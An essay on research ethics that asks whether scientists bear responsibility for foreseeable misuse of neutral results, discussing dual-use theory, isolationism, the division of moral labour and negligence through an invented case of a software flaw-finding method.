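# Researchers' responsibility for the foreseeable harms of publishing neutral technical results

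## What makes a technical result neutral, and what publishing it does

Scientists and engineers sometimes discover things that other people can use to do harm. They must decide whether to publish, when, and in how much detail. The ethics of publication concerns what they owe to the possible victims. The problem has arisen in several sciences. Thomas Douglas (2014) recounts in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* that some physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, doubted whether they should take part. In biology, the worry grew after a group in Australia accidentally made a mouse poxvirus with 100 per cent lethality, and again after two studies produced variants of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets.

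Knowledge of this kind is "dual use", meaning that people can use it for good or harm. The phrase has an older meaning in export control, where it covers goods with both civil and military uses. Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* (2018) warns against confusing the two meanings, since military uses can be good, as when an army doctor treats a soldier's trauma. Thomas Douglas says a dual-use problem arises when someone is considering a project that will probably create or spread such knowledge, and the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether they may proceed.

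Many of the discoveries in question are value-neutral in the plainest sense, which is that their content states what is so, or how something can be done, without stating what ought to be done. A theorem states what follows from certain assumptions, and an algorithm describes how to get from an input to an output. Philosophers disagree about whether a person who publishes only such results has anything to answer for. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that developers can use the supposed neutrality of technology to evade responsibility for its bad consequences. On the view that Thomas Douglas calls scientific isolationism, researchers may make their decisions without morally appraising the likely uses of the knowledge. Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, instead holds them to the same duty of care as everyone else.

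### An invented case

Suppose a small university team finds a general method for locating software flaws, meaning mistakes that let an outsider make a program do something its owner does not want, such as reveal a file of passwords. A skilled analyst might need months to search a large program for these flaws. The team's method takes an afternoon, and it works on nearly any program, even if the searcher has never seen the source code. The team has a proof of why the search is fast and a table of measurements on a few hundred programs.

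People who repair software would want this method, and so would people who break into software, but neither group currently has it. The team has finished the draft of the paper and has to decide what to do with it.

### Three things that "neutral" can mean

When someone on the team says that the result is neutral, they may mean that its content is neutral. If so, they are plainly right, because the draft states that a procedure finds a certain kind of flaw in a certain time and doesn't tell anyone to break into anything. In *Values and the Conduct of Science*, Hugh Lacey (1999) thinks that scientific theories in general are neutral in this sense, because scientists choose the categories of their theories to describe structure, process and law apart from any link with value, so no value judgement follows from the theories.

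She could also mean that the team accepted the result on the evidence alone. Lacey calls this impartiality. In his view, a theory deserves acceptance when, given the available data, it does well by the "cognitive values" (fit with the data, explanatory and predictive power and so on), and moral and social values play no part. If the proof is sound and the team measured honestly, it doesn't matter who hoped for the result or who will profit from it.

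Philosophers disagree about whether any science meets that standard. Observations alone seldom settle which theory to accept because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* explains, a false theory can make true predictions and a failed prediction may result from a false background assumption. Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, goes further and argues that reasoning inside science logically needs non-cognitive values. For example, the number of programs the flaw-finding team must test before it may write "nearly any program" seems to depend partly on how bad it would be to be wrong, say for a hospital that runs the method, finds nothing and stops looking. Lacey (2018), in *Roles For Values In Scientific Activities*, defends impartiality against his critics. But the team's defence does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. Even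 if its claim is as impartial as a claim can be, that does not show who gains from the claim.

Third, she could mean that the result serves all purposes equally, which looks false. An intruder can use a flaw within the hour, while a repairer has to write a correction, test it, and get every owner of the program to install it, which some never will. A large firm with a security staff could run the method on its own systems every night, but a small clinic with ten-year-old software and nobody to maintain it would gain very little and face more intrusions. Repairers may eventually gain more than intruders, but the benefits and dangers still fall on different people in different amounts, and nobody could tell how by inspecting the proof.

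Lacey illustrates the same gap with farming. One can ask how to maximise the yield of a crop under conditions that farmers can copy widely. One can also ask how to grow the crop so that everyone in the region eats well, local people keep control of their farming, and the land stays healthy. Evidence can support answers to both questions, but they call for different kinds of research, and the answers are useful to different people. Research on genetically modified crops, for example, addresses the yield question and suits those who want agriculture to be more commercial. Lacey therefore separates two moments in research. At one, researchers adopt a strategy, which fixes the kinds of theory they will consider and the kinds of data they will collect, and social values may properly influence that choice. At the other, they decide which theory to accept, and social values must not influence that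 decision. The flaw-finding team went through both. It might have asked how to write programs with fewer mistakes, or how to repair mistakes automatically. It chose to ask how to find them, and even strict honesty about the answer does not change the fact that it made that choice.

Lacey's *Conclusion* to his book *Is Science Value Free?* defines neutrality as this evenness of use across the whole stock of accepted theories. For any viable set of values, there must be some soundly accepted theories whose application would significantly further those values. A single paper can neither satisfy nor violate this condition. A critic therefore cannot show that the team violated neutrality merely by showing that its method favors some users over others, since other research may give repairers what this method does not. The team also cannot cite the neutrality of science as a whole as proof that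 its own paper is neutral.

Lacey adds the idea of autonomy, that scientific communities should run their affairs without direction from outside values. People who call science neutral often mean this too, but autonomy concerns how institutions work, not whether a particular result is neutral. The theorem from the flaw-finding project would be just as true if a ministry of defence had ordered the work, and a team working without outside direction can still produce something that mostly helps burglars.

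Philosophers of technology have a parallel argument about tools. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, illustrates the neutrality thesis with a knife, which can kill an innocent person or peel an apple for a starving one, and reports that his colleagues now widely reject the thesis. Heyndels distinguishes a strong version, which says that technological artefacts cannot embody moral values at all, from a weaker one, which says that they embody conflicting values that cancel out. He rejects the strong version because an artefact is more than matter, since people made it for a purpose that an observer can discover. The team probably has the weaker version in mind if it calls the method neutral "because defenders can use it too". Heyndels doubts that values can be added up in this way. If they can, someone has to estimate how many people will use the method for each purpose and with what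 effect, which is work the appeal to neutrality was supposed to spare the team.

### The result and the acts around it

Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, remarks that research results cannot themselves be the perpetrators of misuse. This is true, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because results cannot be innocent either. People are guilty or innocent because of what they do, and any published result involves several actions by people.

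In the invented case, the team chose the project, whether to test the method on copies of programs or on systems that hospitals were using at the time, and whether to include a worked example of breaking into a well-known product. It will also choose when, in what form and to whom to release the work. The team could make each of these choices differently without changing the theorem. Heather Douglas stresses that researchers make many such choices as they tune a method or interpret data, and that the final report may not show them. Thomas Douglas notes that journal editors, policymakers and governments can face the dual-use problem too.

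The true sentence "The spare key is under the third flowerpot" contains no value judgement, and anyone can check it by lifting the pot. Saying it to a guest who has arrived early is helpful, but saying it to a man who has threatened the owner is a serious wrong, even though the words and the evidence for them are the same. So the neutrality of a sentence does not settle whether a person may say it, nor does it count against saying it. Publication is harder to judge because the author cannot choose who reads the result, and a journal's readers include both people who would use it well and people who would use it to do harm.

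Theorists of dual use disagree about the source of the danger. Hähnel divides them into determinists, who look to the properties of the object, intentionalists, who look to the aims of the user, and social contextualists, who look to the setting of its use. He sides with the contextualists but keeps something from each of the others. He adds that some results become dual-use goods only once they have spread. The flaw-finding method is a fair example. Its properties would interest attackers, but it threatens nobody while the team keeps it private, so releasing it matters morally in a way that the truth of the theorem does not.

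### Cause, blame and care

Suppose the team publishes everything, and a thief uses the method to steal a hospital's records. The team is causally responsible for the theft in the sense that publishing the method was one of its causes, along with the thief's decision and the hospital's neglect of its software. Heather Douglas points out that blame requires some causal connection, but that we do not hold people morally responsible for everything they help to cause.

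People are blamed for what they have already done, but a duty of care applies before they act. It is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, and it holds whether or not anything goes wrong. A team that publishes without considering the risks has failed in its duty even if, by luck, no thief ever reads the paper. A team can also contribute to a theft without deserving blame, if it took every reasonable precaution.

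How much care is reasonable depends on what the researchers could have known. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person with their expertise would have anticipated it as a real possibility, even if the team did not. The team need not predict the details, such as which hospital will be attacked. Hähnel is right that nobody can predict which piece of theoretical knowledge someone will use, when, and for what purpose. Still, the team can be expected to foresee that someone might use the method for break-ins, but not that a chemist will one day adapt the proof to design a poison.

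Heather Douglas distinguishes two ways of failing to take care, recklessness and negligence, using definitions from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Recklessness is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk. The team is reckless if it expects a wave of break-ins, knows that a month's delay would prevent most of them, and publishes that night to beat a rival. Negligence is creating an unreasonable risk without noticing it, when one should have. The team is negligent if no one considers that intruders might read the paper.

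Feinberg's account of negligence covers not only people who forgot about a risk but also those who considered it and misjudged it through haste, bad judgement or a refusal to look, so holding a meeting about misuse does not clear the team. But a risk can be large and known and still be reasonable. Heather Douglas contrasts a driver who speeds through a city to get a badly injured person to hospital with one who speeds for fun. Similarly, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* states that, in criminal law, a person who serves a proper purpose may create even a substantial risk without being reckless.

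Much careless publication would be open to moral criticism without meeting the *Model Penal Code*'s standards for recklessness or negligence. The Code, a template for the criminal laws of American states, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". For both recklessness and negligence, it requires a gross deviation from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do.

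These categories are somewhat harder to apply when a paper is released to the whole world. Suppose 100,000 people read it, and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of using it for a break-in. Any given reader is almost certainly harmless, but the expected number of misusers is ten, and the chance that there are none is 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, or about one in 22,000. Under the Code, a person brings about a result knowingly, which is graver than recklessly, if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. With these figures, misuse by somebody is practically certain, though whether publishing *causes* what a thief then chooses to do is a further question.

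### What an author can choose

Publication is any act that makes a result available to people outside the group that produced it, in full or in part. It comes in more varieties than the usual yes or no suggests. The flaw-finding team could choose among at least these:

- Full publication. The proof, the measurements and a working program go out together, to anyone who wants them.
- Delay. The same material goes out later. This helps only if somebody uses the time to repair things.
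- Omission of details. The team announces the result and keeps back a crucial step. Readers still learn that the thing is possible, and for a capable rival that may be a good part of the work.
- Tiered access. Everyone gets the paper, but only approved applicants get the program or the missing step. Somebody then has to decide who counts as a defender.
- Private notice to defenders, so that they can make repairs before the public hears anything. For a single flaw in a single product this is simple enough. A general method has no single owner to warn, so the team might run it on the most widely used programs and send each maintainer the flaws it finds, without the method.
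- Silence. The team tells nobody.

The team can combine several of these options. For example, it could warn maintainers now, publish the paper in six months and never release the program. The theorem and the evidence for it are the same whichever options the team picks, so the theorem's neutrality cannot be a reason to prefer full publication to delay, or delay to silence.

Withholding a method also has foreseeable victims, namely the people whose software someone could have repaired. The flaws were in the programs before the team arrived, and if it says nothing they stay there for the next person who works out how to find them. Scientists expect one another to share important results, as Heather Douglas observes, though commercial secrecy has been weakening that expectation. Silence may still look safe, because a team that does nothing seems to cause nothing, and the law leans that way.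 Under the *Model Penal Code*, a failure to act creates liability only where the law defining the offence expressly makes it enough or where some other law imposes a duty to act.

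## The view that the uses of knowledge are not the scientist's responsibility

Several eminent scientists have said that scientists are not responsible for how their findings are used. If that were so, the flaw-finding team would not have to weigh publication against silence. The scientists' reasons differ, and some support the freedom to start research more strongly than the freedom to publish any result.

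### What defenders of the view said

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the 1946 Nobel Prize for experiments at very high pressure, took this position within months of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Harvard Crimson's *Prof. Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945) reports him telling a public meeting that "the responsibility for this weapon falls upon the shoulders of the government" and the people. In 1948 *Time* quoted him as saying, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there." He gave a fuller argument in *Scientists and Social Responsibility*, which Jalloh (2024) discusses alongside Bridgman's other writings and letters in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*. Bridgman thought that understanding nature takes everything people have, so in attempting it "man can dare to accept no handicaps". He called artificial limits on a scientist's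 tools or subject matter "unthinkable", and he saw the growing demand that scientists take responsibility for the consequences of their discoveries as a threat to their freedom.

The German philosopher Hermann Lübbe defended a similar idea, freedom from constant moral self-examination. This freedom is attractive because a mathematician who had to consider who might one day abuse each lemma would prove little.

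Readers disagree about how much Bridgman was claiming. Jalloh reports that Heather Douglas finds a strong and a weak version of his argument. In the strong version, discovery is worth any harm it causes. In the weak version, responsibility for results would burden scientists so heavily that science would work badly, and society would lose more than it gained. Jalloh instead reads Bridgman as saying that only the values internal to science, above all intellectual integrity, count for a scientist *as a scientist*, though the same person may have other duties as a citizen.

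Bridgman's wartime work fits Jalloh's reading fairly well. He seems to have volunteered for the Manhattan Project, where he measured how uranium and plutonium behave under great pressure. Such work contributed to the design of implosion bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. His measurements were about as value-neutral as a result can be. He did not publish some of the 1945 plutonium figures until 1959. Jalloh concludes that Bridgman objected to obligations that other people imposed on scientists, but not to those that scientists took on freely.

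The biologist Lewis Wolpert instead distinguished science from technology. In *The Medawar Lecture 1998 Is science dangerous?* (2005), he argued that reliable scientific knowledge is value-free, that technology is not, and that scientists are "not responsible for the technological applications of science". His examples are mostly facts that somebody might find unwelcome. In The Independent's *Ethics don't come into it*, he wrote that it is neither good nor bad that we are not at the centre of the universe, and in an interview for Web of Stories he said the same about genes for homosexuality, if there are any.

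These are good examples of neutral content, but the flaw-finding method differs from a fact such as the earth not being at the centre of the universe. It is a procedure, and someone could use it to break into a hospital's computers. Wolpert could reply that such a method counts as technology, but then his defence does not cover it, or probably many other algorithms, even though an algorithm recommends nothing. His distinction may still cover the team's proof, but not its working program.

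Roger Guillemin, another Nobel laureate, made the same distinction in a 1979 letter to *Time*, after the magazine printed a story about cruise missiles in its science section. Guillemin wrote, in a passage that Thomas Douglas quotes, that the missiles were "not science but technology and engineering", and that the use and misuse of knowledge were "the realm of politicians, engineers and technologists".

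J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the atomic bomb and had once been Bridgman's student, was more torn. In *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), he said that physicists had "known sin", but he also thought that a scientist's true responsibility was to "the integrity and vigor of his science". He did not object to scientists taking responsibility for the consequences of their work, but he expected it to achieve very little, and he thought that at its worst it gave them an excuse to intrude into fields they knew nothing about. He called the hope that honest science would lead to good uses "a tragic naivete".

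Oppenheimer also told a story, relevant to Wolpert and Guillemin, about the mathematician David Hilbert, who once had to assure a gathering of engineers that science and technology were not enemies. Hilbert told them that the two could not be enemies because they had nothing to do with one another. Oppenheimer thought physicists could no longer say this, since the physics behind the bomb "came straight out of our laboratories and our journals".

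### From a neutral result to a blameless author

Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, calls the usual argument the "scientific firewall". Science is ethically neutral and scientists have a duty to investigate all of nature, so only technologists, engineers and politicians are to blame for what people do with the discoveries. For a single published result, the part of the argument that concerns neutrality goes like this:

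1. The result states only what is so, or how something can be done.
2. So the result does not recommend any harmful use.
3. So the author does not answer for harmful uses.

The step from 1 to 2 is sound, but the step from 2 to 3 depends on a premise that defenders of the view seldom state, something like *a person who supplies information is responsible for its uses only if the information recommends them*. This premise is hard to believe once stated. Someone who tells a threatening man where his victim keeps her spare key has recommended nothing, but could not excuse the act by saying that they had only stated a fact.

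Defenders of the view therefore need some other premise, and they offer several. They argue that knowledge is worth having whatever people do with it, that nobody can tell in advance how people will use it, and that controlling its use is someone else's job. But if one of these arguments succeeds, it relieves the author of responsibility for a reason that has little to do with the absence of value judgements in her paper. A political pamphlet is full of recommendations, yet its effects may be just as unpredictable as those of a theorem, and a public official could be in charge of controlling them too.

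Koepsell adds that the firewall argument works best for discoveries with good uses as well as bad ones. He imagines a scientist who works out how to double the yield of a hydrogen bomb and realises that the idea is useful only for offensive weapons. Politicians would still decide whether to build the bomb, but the scientist could not say that he had given them something valuable that they might misuse.

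### Freedom from interference and freedom from moral appraisal

Thomas Douglas begins by separating scientific isolationism from what he calls scientific libertarianism, the claim that the state and others outside science should leave scientists largely free to choose their aims and methods. People often make the two claims together. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American research during the Second World War, combined them in 1945, when he called for an end to wartime controls and then said that progress comes from researchers who choose their own subjects "in the manner dictated by their curiosity".

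Libertarianism gives scientists a claim against interference by others, while isolationism permits them to skip any moral appraisal of how people will use their findings. Someone can have the claim without the permission. For example, a novelist has a right to publish a cruel portrait of her sister without interference from a censor, but she still has to ask herself whether she ought to publish it.

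Libertarianism would settle whether a government should censor papers in synthetic biology. It doesn't help a scientist who faces no legal obstacle and wants to know what she should do. The flaw-finding team is in this position. If Jalloh is right that Bridgman mainly opposed obligations imposed from outside, then much of Bridgman's case supports libertarianism, and the team can accept all of it and still not know whether to publish.

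### Full isolationism and the makers of other tools

Thomas Douglas argues that a researcher who faces a dual-use problem has to address it somehow. One way is to carry out what he calls a use assessment, in which she works out how people will probably use the knowledge and judges, partly on that basis, whether she may proceed. Another way is to escape the problem by changing the circumstances, for example by finding a way to prevent the misuse without losing the good uses. The flaw-finding team would escape the problem if it could first build a program that repaired every flaw its method could find. An isolationist says that the researcher doesn't have to do either.

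A duty to assess how results will be used is much weaker than a duty to withhold them. The team might consider who will use its method, decide that repairers will gain far more than intruders, and publish everything. Isolationists and their critics disagree only about whether the team may refuse to make this assessment.

Douglas starts with the broadest version of the view, then weakens it in stages to see whether any version does what its defenders want. *Full isolationism* is the view that nobody deciding whether to pursue a project or policy is morally required to assess the likely uses of the knowledge at stake. It has no exceptions for especially dangerous projects, and it applies to universities, funders and governments as well as scientists.

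He argues that the presumption is against this view, because of how people think about other tools. Most people believe that an arms manufacturer should consider the risk of misuse when it decides which weapons to make and whom to sell them to. They would say the same about a firm whose components mostly go into harmless products but can also go into weapons, and about a firm whose household cleaning chemicals can be used to make illegal drugs. Scientific knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses, so unless it differs in some relevant way, those who produce or spread it should also consider its likely uses, at least in some cases.

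An arms manufacturer may object that it does not intend the misuse and is not directly responsible for it. Douglas allows that this might weaken its obligation somewhat, but thinks some obligation remains. The same would be true of an author who says she only wanted to advance her field.

Unlike a chemical supplier, who can turn away one suspicious customer and still serve the rest, an author who publishes a paper cannot withhold it from particular readers. She therefore has fewer ways to act on an assessment of how her work might be used. But she also has more reason to make one before publishing, because she cannot take a method back once strangers have learned it.

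### Knowledge as valuable in itself

Knowledge may also differ from cleaning fluid in being worth having for its own sake. Marie Curie told an audience at Vassar College in 1921 that scientific work "must be done for itself, for the beauty of science". She said nobody knew that hospitals would find radium useful when she and her colleagues were working on it. Koepsell quotes a less flattering example from the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, who said that the chemist Irving Langmuir found any truth beautiful in its own right and "didn't give a damn who got it next".

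Thomas Douglas points out that Curie was defending research with no obvious benefits, which is different from defending research with obvious dangers. He is willing to suppose that knowledge is valuable in itself, but isolationism does not follow from this. If knowledge also has good and bad effects, the natural conclusion is that both its intrinsic value and its effects count. Isolationism requires the further claim that the value of knowledge overrides all, or nearly all, other considerations.

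Douglas thinks the view that discovery is worth any sacrifice has absurd consequences. A society that held this view would spend vastly more on science than any society does now, and would pay for hospitals, schools and defence only so far as they helped scientists make progress. If Bridgman held this view, his argument fails for that reason.

Bridgman did sometimes write as if he meant it. In 1946, before the American nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, he wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about the possibility that a bomb would make the ocean explode. He said that if the ocean survived and the public later learned that scientists had taken the chance without doing everything they could to rule out an explosion, people might turn against science and destroy it. This worried him more than the explosion, which "would not very much affect a world of dead men".

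Even so, the letter is an argument for taking precautions. Heather Douglas makes a similar argument against Bridgman, using the fear that the first test of an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. She takes this case to show that scientists must think about consequences to do science at all. But both cases concern an experiment that is dangerous in itself. An isolationist could demand the strictest laboratory safety and still consistently hold that what other people later do with the results is not her concern. The comparison with arms manufacturers and chemical firms is more damaging to the isolationist's position, because there too the harm comes from what customers do with the product.

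The value of knowledge also supports releasing some things more than others. The flaw-finding team's proof explains why the search is fast, and a reader who follows it understands something new. The working program gives its user a list of flaws but may teach him nothing. If understanding is what has value in itself, that is a reason to publish the proof but hardly a reason to publish the program. It is also only a weak reason against delaying the proof six months, since readers will understand it just as well then.

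### Whether anyone can predict the uses

Wolpert thought science is unpredictable by nature. Oppenheimer similarly said that no scientist could hope to evaluate what his work would eventually produce for other people, except that it would produce knowledge if it was sound.

Thomas Douglas distinguishes a scientist's uncertainty about what she will find from her uncertainty about who will use it and for what, which may remain after she has found it. He notes that people deciding whether to spread existing knowledge are much less uncertain about what that knowledge is. So the appeal to unpredictability is weaker for publication than for research. The flaw-finding team could not be sure that a fast method existed when it began its project, but now it has the method.

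The team remains uncertain about who will use the method, but this does not make use assessments futile. Douglas asks us to imagine that scientists know of a clear mechanism by which a finding could help produce a weapon, and have evidence that some group wants such a weapon for terrorism. Other things being equal, misuse of this finding is more likely than misuse of one for which they know of no such mechanism or group, so it would be odd to say that the information about mechanism and motive had no predictive value.

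This is a good answer to the charge of futility, but it shows only that scientists can sometimes rank findings by danger. An author cannot use it to judge how probable the misuse is, or whether the good uses will outweigh the misuse.

A more modest argument is that assessing the uses of research is not worth the time it takes. If scientists had to assess the uses of every experiment and paper, they would have much less time for science, and the assessments would still be uncertain. Bridgman's worry about handicaps, on the weak reading, is of this sort. Douglas replies that much of the work could go to a specialist agency, which could advise journal editors and policymakers as well as scientists. He adds that an assessment need not involve elaborate calculation. A rough rule may be enough, such as that research with obvious applications in warfare is more likely than other research to end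 up in military use.

Douglas also returns to the arms trade. Suppose a government is deciding whether to let manufacturers sell weapons to rebels in a civil war. Nobody can say with confidence who will have the weapons in ten years or what they will do with them, but few people would think the government could therefore ignore the question. He says it isn't obvious that the uses of scientific knowledge are much harder to predict than this, especially in the applied sciences.

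The uses of some pure research are probably harder to predict. In those cases the later harm may not have been foreseeable, and the author can fairly plead ignorance. The team that found the flaw could not, because it could foresee break-ins.

### Leaving the judgement to regulators

Thomas Douglas then considers a narrower view, *restricted isolationism*, which holds that individual researchers and research groups need not morally appraise the likely uses of their knowledge, but does not exempt governments or the scientific community as a whole. Guillemin, Curie and Oppenheimer may have meant only this, since they did not explicitly extend their remarks to governments or other institutions. One argument for the view is that somebody else would soon produce the same knowledge anyway. Douglas has several doubts about this argument and finds the idea of a division of moral labour more promising.

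The idea is that people can sometimes achieve a moral aim more efficiently by dividing responsibilities among themselves. The political philosopher John Rawls wanted society's basic institutions to secure distributive justice, so that individuals could pursue their own ends within them. Many occupations have similar arrangements. A defence lawyer argues for her client and leaves it to the court system to produce just verdicts. A doctor does what is best for her patient, while other people decide how to share out the hospital's money. Some people would defend a shopkeeper who cuts his prices to drive out a new competitor, even though this can seriously harm the competitor, on the ground that a regulated market serves everyone better in the end.

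In science, the equivalent would be for public bodies to judge how people are likely to use knowledge, while scientists pursue the truth within the rules those bodies set. Douglas thinks this would be more efficient in several ways. Scientists and regulators would not both assess the same work. The assessors could combine scientific, security and ethical expertise, which few research groups can do. An agency could also often assess a whole kind of research at once instead of examining each project.

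The division of moral labour is the strongest argument for isolationism because it doesn't require denying, as the other arguments did, that the uses of knowledge matter morally and that somebody can and should assess them. It gives a reason why the scientist need not be that person. It also gives a reason why the people Guillemin named in his letter should be solely responsible, which he does not do in the words that Douglas quotes. Lübbe's freedom from constant self-examination makes sense on this view too, since a lawyer does not stop before every question to ask whether her client deserves to win. And if Oppenheimer was right that scientists are often out of their depth in other fields, they have a reason to leave the assessment to people with the right training.

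Douglas's first objection is that the division of labour is an ideal that works only if both sides do their part, just as a lawyer can leave the verdict to the court only because there is a court. If regulators do not assess the uses of research, nobody with special expertise is assessing them and there are no economies of scale, so the reasons for leaving the matter to regulators no longer apply. It is then no longer clear that scientists may do only the share they would have had in the ideal arrangement.

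When Douglas wrote in 2014, regulators were doing only some of this work. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had begun to advise on publishing microbiological research that seemed open to misuse. But the committees that review research on human subjects generally looked at how scientists would carry out the work, and had no instructions to consider whether other people might misuse the results. Research without human subjects usually had no ethical review at all. Many funders asked about a project's good uses, but most did not ask about its bad ones. Koepsell had complained in 2009 that no regulatory body had to vet research whose dangers lay in its possible future effects on populations, ecosystems or humanity as a whole.

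An ethics committee of this kind would be little help to the flaw-finding team. It might ask whether the tests had exposed any patients' records, then approve the project without discussing how burglars might use the method. Although the project would have been through ethical review, the team could not truthfully say that anyone else had assessed the uses of its method.

This objection depends on the state of regulation, so thorough and competent regulators could in principle remove it. Douglas's second objection applies even then. He compares two arrangements. In the first, regulators do all the assessing. In the second, regulators do most of it, but scientists must make at least a cursory assessment when there is a clear and severe risk that people will use the knowledge in very bad ways despite the regulators' best policies. The second arrangement would add very little to scientists'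 work, because such cases are rare and a cursory assessment is quick, and it could prevent some disasters. So it is hard to see how the first arrangement could be more efficient.

Another reason for preferring some involvement by scientists is that regulators can only assess work they have heard of, and the researcher who develops a new method usually knows about it before anyone outside her group. If she never considers its uses, she will not know that there is anything to report. Officials would then have to discover the danger themselves, perhaps by reading the published paper when potential misusers can read it too.

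The professional roles that the argument starts from also have limits of this sort. A lawyer may press her client's case without worrying much about the other side, but few people think she may help him find a witness he plans to kill, and she does not need a judge to tell her so.

Douglas tentatively concludes that only a much weaker form of isolationism can be defended. In most cases, individual scientists and research groups need not consider how people might misuse their results. In the rare cases where there is a clear and severe risk of misuse, they must make at least a cursory assessment of how their results might be used. The exemption for ordinary cases also assumes that regulators are doing their part, which he thinks is open to question.

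This is of little use to someone who hoped that isolationism would resolve a dual-use problem. Such problems normally arise only where the risk is clear and severe, and the weakened view excludes those cases. Its permission covers the great majority of papers, but they don't raise dual-use problems.

The view may also be slightly narrower than it sounds, because a scientist cannot tell whether her result is one of the rare dangerous ones without thinking about its uses. For most results, a moment's thought is enough. A topologist who has classified a new family of knots can see at once that the classification is of no use to criminals. A team whose theorem exposes a security flaw has to think for longer, although its theorem is just as neutral as hers.

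## The view that scientists answer for foreseeable misuse as anyone else does

Heather Douglas, in *The Dark Side of Science*, dismisses as "sophistry" the claim that researchers are not responsible for how society uses their work. Her main argument that they are responsible, from 2003, starts from a duty that everyone has and asks what could excuse a scientist from it. Thomas Douglas asked how much of the judging of uses scientists could leave to regulators, and Heather Douglas asks what scientists would have to give up in return.

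### What a role can excuse

Everyone has a duty not to be reckless or negligent. In Douglas's example, someone burns the brush off a field in a dry summer with no plan for controlling the fire. If the fire spreads beyond his land, he is responsible for the damage, even though he only wanted to clear his own field.

People also have role responsibilities, which come with a position. Scientists must report data honestly, respond to valid criticism, review one another's papers and train new scientists. A role usually adds to a person's duties. A woman who becomes a mother has new duties to her child, but she still owes everyone else what she owed them before.

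Occasionally a role takes a duty away. If a client tells his defence lawyer about an old burglary, the lawyer need not report it, though Douglas thinks anyone else would have to. She finds this acceptable because other people in the justice system have the job of uncovering crime.

So being a scientist could exempt someone from the general duty only if some other institution weighed the harms instead. Douglas says no adequate institution exists. The police don't meet this need, even though breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime whoever supplied the method, because they would usually arrive after the thief had taken the records. Nobody has the job of judging, before the flaw-finding team publishes, whether the paper's benefits outweigh the harm from break-ins.

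A defender of the exemption could also say that truth is so valuable that scientists need no substitute. Thomas Douglas's objection to putting knowledge above everything applies here too. Heather Douglas adds that parents do not offer their children for chemical tests, however much scientists would learn.

### Responsibility or control

Douglas considers what the missing institution would have to be like if a society tried to create it. The boards that review research on human subjects look at a project at one stage, but scientists make choices with consequences throughout a project. Overseers who took over all of the general responsibility would therefore have to follow the work at every stage, with the authority to change it. Scientists could then escape the responsibility only by giving up most of their control over their own research. Bridgman wanted scientists to have autonomy without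 the responsibility, which this argument rules out.

Douglas also considers a compromise in which scientists think about consequences only while designing a study. She rejects it because studies rarely go as planned. The flaw-finding team might plan to test its method on old office programs and then discover that it also works on the software in hospital drug pumps. That discovery would call for more thought about misuse than anything in the original plan.

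Douglas's argument is more convincing about choices inside research than about publication. Publishing is largely one decision, made when the result already exists for someone else to read. A reviewer could decide whether to release the flaw-finding paper without having watched a year of experiments, and the team would keep control of everything else it did. The team would therefore lose far less autonomy than Douglas fears for research as a whole. She could reply that the reviewer would depend on what the team told him, because scientists usually know the errors and uncertainties in their work best. That is a good reason for authors to keep some of the responsibility, but it does not show that they must keep the final decision.

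### What a reasonable researcher would have foreseen

Douglas applies the reasonable-person test to scientists by holding them to the level of foresight expected in their research community. She thinks the test may be easier to apply to them than to the average citizen, because scientists belong to close communities, routinely discuss what their results imply, and argue about risk in journals. They also write papers to convince readers that the work matters, which takes some thought about its effects. An investigator can therefore find out what worried people in the field at the time.

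Suppose the flaw-finding team's field has been arguing about misuse for two years, and two members of the team attended a morning conference session on whether intruders would adopt automated search. If the team then publishes without considering intruders, it is negligent, and it cannot plead that the risk was obscure. If it remembers the session, concludes that the harm will outweigh the good, and publishes anyway, it is reckless.

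Suppose instead that nobody could have expected the harm. Five years after publication, an engineer finds that a lemma in the proof also helps people forge bank transfers, through a branch of mathematics the team had never studied. The team helped cause the forgeries but is not to blame for them, since no reasonable colleague would have anticipated them. It would lose this excuse if it heard about the forgeries and then published a stronger version of the lemma.

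In a third version, the team estimates that the paper will lead to 150 extra break-ins in the first year but prevent 400 over the next few, as maintainers find and repair flaws. If these estimates are good, the team can be justified in publishing even though it knows the risk is large. But Douglas also expects scientists to take reasonable steps to reduce the harm. If a month's warning to maintainers would cut the 150 break-ins to 40 and barely delay the benefits, publishing tonight would cause 110 more break-ins for almost no benefit, and the paper's overall benefit would not excuse them.

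The total also doesn't show who is harmed. Small clinics that cannot repair their software might suffer most of the 150 break-ins, while large firms avoid most of the 400. Douglas leaves open how to weigh such harms. She notes that theories of negligence have usually been utilitarian, adding up costs and benefits, but that Kenneth Simons has argued for a deontological approach, based on what people owe one another. On that approach, the clinics might have a complaint that no benefit to the firms could outweigh.

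A field that could have discussed a danger but never did is harder to judge. Under Douglas's test, a member of such a field might escape blame by pointing out that none of her colleagues had thought about intruders either. Lefevere and Schliesser (2014), in *Private Epistemic Virtue, Public Vices*, object that Douglas assumes scientific fields are communities whose members communicate. Writing about scientists who advise on policy, they describe the "Everybody-Did-It" syndrome, a symptom of collective negligence. They argue that a scientific community can be morally responsible for consequences that neither it nor its members foresaw.

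Douglas could answer that a reasonable researcher is not the same as an average one, so a whole field can fall short. This seems right, but it makes her test harder to apply, because an investigator who learns from old journals what a field discussed would still have to judge what it should have discussed.

Specialists may also be poor at predicting misuse. Douglas says that while research is under way, presumably only the scientist can fully appreciate its potential implications. Her best examples are the physicists who checked whether an atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, and the biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they had found ways to make it safer. These scientists were predicting how atoms and microbes would behave, which was their own subject, whereas the flaw-finding team has to predict how thieves will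 behave, which a detective would probably do better.

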